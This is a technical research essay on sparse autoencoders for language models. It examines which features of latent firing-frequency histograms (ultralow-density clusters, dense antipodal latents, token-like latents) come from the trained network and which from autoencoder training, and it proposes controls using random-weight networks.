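The benchmark could help settle whether the measured histogram matches the planted one. The planted histogram should rise steeply from the common features towards the rarer ones. If the power law is rescaled linearly, about 1,000 features fire on 1% to 10% of samples and about 11,000 on 0.1% to 1%. On real activations, Gao and colleagues measured latent frequencies over 15 million tokens and found that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve with a single peak. If an autoencoder trained on the benchmark also gave a bell curve, the shape would come from the autoencoder, since the planted features aren't distributed that way.

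## Which parts of the histogram depend on a trained network?

Training changes how often a network's own neurons fire. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that about half of the ReLU outputs inside a transformer were non-zero at initialisation, because random weights produce roughly equal numbers of positive and negative inputs to the ReLU. After training, very few were non-zero.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. With TopK, the latents' average firing frequency is L0 divided by the dictionary width, so training the network can't change it. Training could still change the shape of the histogram, and the evidence differs for the rarest latents, the dense ones and those in between.

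### The ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues wanted every latent to be either meaningful or dead, but many fired extremely rarely, and almost none of these had a clear meaning. In one run, the histogram has a peak near one token in 10 million for these latents and another near one in 100,000 for the rest, nearly all of which looked interpretable. Bricken and colleagues called the rarely firing group the ultralow-density cluster and wrote that it "appears to be an artifact of the autoencoder training process".

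One reason to believe them is that longer training killed more of these latents. If the latents had represented real but rare properties of the network, more examples should have made them more accurate. With a large dictionary and a strong L1 penalty, however, the two groups often overlapped in frequency, and Bricken and colleagues also needed each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors to tell them apart.

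Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found a much larger cluster and interpreted it differently. He trained an autoencoder on another one-layer language model. None of its latents were dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder vectors of these rare latents nearly all pointed in the same direction, although their decoder vectors did not. One input activated 95% of the rare latents. When he trained a second autoencoder from a different random seed, its rare latents shared the same direction (the cosine between the two was 0.96). Nanda took this to suggest that the direction is "a true thing about the model and not just an autoencoder artifact", though he couldn't work out what it meant.

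Nanda's cluster of rare latents may not be the same as the one in Bricken and colleagues' run, because his cutoff of one in 10,000 would include even the interpretable peak in their run. His result also shows why the number of latents on the left side of a histogram is a poor count of rare features. His rare latents have nearly the same encoder direction, so counting each as a separate feature would count that direction many times. When latents share a direction and differ only in threshold, each one fires on every token that activates a latent with a higher threshold.

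The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Both of Nanda's autoencoders received activations from the same transformer, so the second seed rules out an accident of initialisation but not a general tendency of L1 training. A reader of his post suggested one such tendency, in which the penalty keeps pushing latents that don't help the reconstruction to fire less, so they may all end up pointing in whichever direction makes them fire least. That direction would depend on the activations, so the latents would converge on it with every seed, even though they represent nothing. Nanda's attempt to remove the cluster fits this explanation. He trained a new autoencoder whose weights had to stay at right angles to the shared direction, and another cluster formed along a new direction.

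Training an L1 autoencoder on a network with random weights would be a better test. If the cluster still appeared, nothing the transformer learned could be necessary for it, though the architecture or the text might contribute. If it didn't appear, that would support Nanda's reading, but the cluster might still come from a side effect of training, such as a few very large activations, rather than from anything the network uses.

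Nobody seems to have published such a histogram. The best autoencoder to check would be the one Bricken and colleagues trained on their shuffled transformer, because those that Heap and colleagues trained on random versions of Pythia are mostly TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty to push the firing frequencies of useless latents towards zero.

Not every autoencoder has a cluster of ultra-rare latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents has a long-tailed histogram with no large group at the rare end, and no latent is dead, defined as going a million tokens without firing. Latents that fired on one token in 10 million would have counted as dead under that test. Nanda also found few ultra-rare latents when he repeated his experiment on a two-layer model, though he had switched to a different set of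 activations. These experiments changed too many things at once to show whether the network or the autoencoder caused the difference.

The starting weights of the autoencoder can also affect the number of live latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from ten initialisations, using the same batches in the same order. The median run had 2,864 live latents with the standard setup and 2,106 with an alternative initialisation. L0 was 64 in both cases, and the unexplained variance was similar (0.68% and 0.75%). Dividing L0 by the number of live latents shows that the average live latent fired on about 2.2% and 3.0% of tokens, respectively. A difference of this size between a trained and a random network would therefore be weak evidence of learning unless the autoencoders were initialised in the same way.

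### Dense latents

Sun and colleagues have the best evidence that a visible part of the histogram comes from the activations rather than the autoencoder. In their refitting test, few dense latents returned after they deleted the subspace that the original ones spanned. The result was the same for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, both trained on a billion tokens at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They also found that the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps. Longer training therefore doesn't remove these latents, whereas it did remove some of Bricken and colleagues' ultralow-frequency latents.

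Dense latents also have an unusual geometry. Many come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, which Sun and colleagues measure with an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent $i$. If both pairs of vectors are exactly opposite, each cosine is −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens score above 0.9.

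A pair like this reconstructs a single line through activation space. It takes two latents, one for each end, because a latent cannot output a negative number. If the activation's position along the line follows a bell curve and each latent's threshold is half a standard deviation from the centre, each latent fires on about 31% of tokens. This explanation does not require a trained network, because any activations with one direction of very high variance could produce such a pair, including matched Gaussian noise.

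Sun and colleagues also sorted dense latents into classes. They didn't test a random network, so the last column below is inferred from how each class works:

| Class | What the latents track | Expected with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Possible, at least for the start of the text |
| Context-binding | The current topic of a passage, which differs from text to text | Unlikely, since steering them changes what the model writes about |
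| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token prediction | Unlikely, since a random output matrix has no such subspace |
| Alphabet | Next tokens that begin with a given letter | Unlikely, since random weights don't link latents to letters |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Unlikely with random embeddings, possible with learned ones |
| PCA | The direction of highest variance | Likely |

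A random network might have position latents because attention averages over more tokens later in a text, which changes the activation systematically. Heap and colleagues' noise control weakly supports this. Some of its latents had printed examples that all came at the start of a text, but the control used trained weights.

The classes that seem to need training are common at layer 25, the model's last layer. Nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents there, and alphabet latents 20%. If the two classes don't overlap much, more than half of the layer's dense latents depend on the trained output matrix. The number of dense latents also rises in the last two layers. Such a rise has no obvious cause in a random network, so training probably makes the most difference in the last layers. In the middle layers, where the fraction of dense latents is stable, training may or may not make a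 difference.

These are predictions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they explained less than half of the dense latents they studied. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. No published study seems to count dense latents in a random network. Repeating the refitting test there wouldn't settle the question by itself, because deleting the subspace of a random network's dense latents would probably remove those latents too. It would be more useful to compare how many dense latents trained and random networks have, and what those latents respond to.

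### The same frequency, different latents

Between the ultralow and dense latents, a random network's histogram could be wide because of single-token latents alone. Even if it matched the trained network's histogram exactly, the two networks' latents could be quite different.

Consider a latent that fires on word $w$ only in context $c$. Its firing frequency is

$$p = f(w)\,P(c \mid w)$$

where $f(w)$ is the word's frequency and $P(c \mid w)$ is the share of its occurrences in that context. Suppose "the" makes up 7% of the text and 0.2% of its occurrences are in writing about physics. A latent for "the" in physics then fires on 0.014% of tokens, or one in about 7,000. In the 50,000-item Zipfian vocabulary used earlier, the item at about rank 630 has the same frequency. A latent for that item and the latent for "the" in physics would go in the same bar, although only one of them depends on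 context.

Such latents are common. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for "the", including separate ones for physics and mathematics. Latents for broader ideas can fall in the same bar of the histogram, because they fire on many words whose frequencies add up.

*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark of latents from public autoencoders, shows the overlap. It sorts latents by firing frequency, by the variety of words they fire on and by a third property called locality, with three levels of each. All 27 combinations contain at least four latents:

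| Firing frequency | Low variety | Medium variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 21 | 13 |
| Medium | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| High | 22 | 19 | 20 |

These counts, summed over locality, show that each frequency level contains both latents tied to few words and latents that fire on many. They can't be used to estimate how common each type is in a whole dictionary, because the benchmark's makers chose which latents to include.

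Heap and colleagues' entropy results make it likely that trained and random networks differ in this way, at least in later layers. Another measure separates them too. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders in pairs, one on the input and one on the output of a step in a language model's computation. They then calculated how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes. The table of these values is called the Jacobian. It was always sparser for trained networks than for randomly re-initialised ones, so each output latent depended on fewer inputs. The gap held for ordinary autoencoders and grew when the autoencoders were trained to make the Jacobian sparse. Neither measure uses firing frequency, so trained and random networks could differ clearly on both and still have identical histograms.

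### Removing words with a lookup table

An experimenter can separate words from contexts more directly by giving the autoencoder the words for free. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm add a lookup table to the decoder, with one learned vector for every item in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{t}_v$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_v$ is the table's vector for the current token $v$. The encoder stays the same. The table already supplies the part of the activation that depends only on the current token, so representing that part in the latents is less useful.

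On GPT-2, the table removed many of the latents that resembled single tokens, and the autoencoders reached the same effect on the model's predictions with about an eighth of the training. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 latents of each kind by hand for complexity, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK, though they warn that the sample is small.

As a control for frequency, the table would work best on a random network. At the embedding layer, every activation is the token's vector, so the table alone could reconstruct everything and an L1 autoencoder would need no latents. In deeper layers, the remaining latents would have to represent what random attention brings in from other positions. Subtracting the token part from a trained network would leave its context-dependent latents, and an experimenter could compare the remaining latents' histograms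 for the two networks. Nobody seems to have tried this.

A TopK autoencoder would obscure the result, because exactly $k$ latents fire on every token however little is left to reconstruct. With an L1 or JumpReLU autoencoder, L0 can fall, and the size of the drop at the same reconstruction quality would show how much of the activity the words had accounted for.

The table also depends only on the current token, and many of the latents Dooms and Wilhelm categorised still responded to parts of words or short sequences such as "shown that". Some common word pairs are much more frequent than others, so the histogram could stay wide without any abstract latents. At layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2, between 10% and 50% of the tokenized autoencoders' latents were dead, generally more than in ordinary autoencoders. Dead latents raise the average frequency of the live ones, which an experimenter could mistake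 for a change in what the live latents represent.

### How to control a claim about frequency

To test whether a trained network has more rare latents than chance would give, a researcher should compare its autoencoder with one trained on a randomised copy of the network, at the same width and L0. Width alone shifts the histogram, as He and colleagues found. Under an L1 penalty, L0 can differ several-fold between kinds of activations even when the penalty is the same, so the researcher has to adjust the penalty until the two L0s match.

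The autoencoders should also match in the rest of their training, including the number of tokens, the initialisation and any method for reviving dead latents. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) changed only the objective, so that the autoencoder had to reconstruct well with any number of active latents from 1 to 128. The resulting histogram was skewed towards lower frequencies than that of a standard autoencoder with 128 active latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a method that deliberately sets the histogram by assigning latents to frequency groups and adjusting their encoder biases so that each group fires at a target rate.

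Both autoencoders should then read the same held-out text, and enough of it. If firings are independent, the relative error in a measured frequency is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N p}}$$

for a latent with frequency $p$ on $N$ tokens. Measuring a latent that fires once in a million tokens to within 10% takes at least 100 million tokens.

Matching the mean and variance of the randomised weights, as Heap and colleagues did, is a reasonable start, but the researcher should also check the size of the resulting activations and how unevenly their variance is spread over directions. An untrained network is a useful second control. Korznikov and colleagues tried two kinds of random starting vectors for their frozen autoencoders and used the better one for each main comparison. Choosing the strongest control is sensible, but the choice shouldn't depend on the histogram being tested.

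A single pair of histograms can't show whether a difference comes from the network or from chance. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) trained five TopK autoencoders on one layer of a tiny language model, changing only the seed, and estimated the uncertainty from sampling documents separately from the variation between training runs. A study of firing frequencies needs both estimates, because using more text reduces only the sampling uncertainty. It also needs a new draw of random weights for each control run.

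The latents in a histogram bar can also change from run to run even if the bar's height doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared nine autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Many of the latents that appeared in just one run fired more often than those that appeared in all nine. Song and colleagues found the opposite, with latents that fired often being more consistent across runs, so a researcher can't assume that frequent latents are more likely to recur.

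**Whole distributions.** Comparing means is useless once L0 and width match. Robert Huben (2023) compared entire distributions in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, though of a different quantity, the similarity between latents in two dictionaries. He used the earthmover distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For two dictionaries of $M$ live latents each, the same idea on a logarithmic frequency axis is

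$$d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\log_{10} p_{(i)} - \log_{10} q_{(i)}\right|$$

where $p_{(i)}$ and $q_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th largest frequencies in each dictionary. A distance of 1 means that the average latent would have to move by one bar. The researcher should report dead latents separately.

Huben also measured the distances between several random dictionaries, which showed how large a distance chance alone produces. The distances from his learned low-similarity latents to the random dictionaries were within a factor of two of those between the random dictionaries. For frequencies, the distance between trained and random networks should clearly exceed the distances among repeated runs of each. Three runs of each are too few for a convincing test, because six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so a test that compares the real split with all the others can't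 give a p-value below 0.1. With five runs of each, there are 126 ways, and the limit falls below 0.01.

The trained network may have more latents with high token entropy at every frequency. A combined histogram could hide this difference, so the researcher should plot low- and high-entropy latents separately. A latent that fires only five times on the sample can have an entropy of at most $\log 5$, however varied its real triggers are, so rare latents tend to look more tied to particular tokens than they are. Calculating entropy from the same number of firings for every latent avoids this bias.

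### What the controls have shown so far

In this table, "measured" means someone ran the control and reported the result listed, "inferred" means the result follows from other measurements or from theory, and "unknown" means no published result seems to exist.

| Histogram property | Control | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average frequency at a fixed L0 and width | Any change of network | Always L0 divided by width | Inferred (exact arithmetic) |
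| Average frequency under a fixed L1 penalty | Gaussian noise matched to an image model's activations | Four to five times higher on noise | Measured |
| Leftward shift in wider dictionaries | Same trained network and L0 | Occurs without any change in the network | Measured |
| Number of live latents | Same trained network, different initialisation | 2,864 against 2,106 | Measured |
| Share of dead latents | Trained network, frozen random encoder | 1%, against 0.1% with full training | Measured |
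| Shared direction in the ultralow-density cluster | Same network, new autoencoder seed | The direction returns | Measured |
| Existence of the ultralow-density cluster | Random weights | No published histogram | Unknown |
| Dense latents | Delete their subspace and refit | Few return | Measured |
| Dense latents tied to the model's output | Random weights | Should mostly disappear | Inferred |
| Total number of dense latents | Random weights | No published count | Unknown |
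| Token-like slope in the middle | Random weights | Expected from word frequencies | Inferred |
| Variety of words per latent | Random weights | Lower in later layers than in the trained network | Measured |
| Width and shape of the whole histogram | Random weights | No published comparison | Unknown |
| Width and shape of the whole histogram | Synthetic features with equal frequencies | No published comparison | Unknown |
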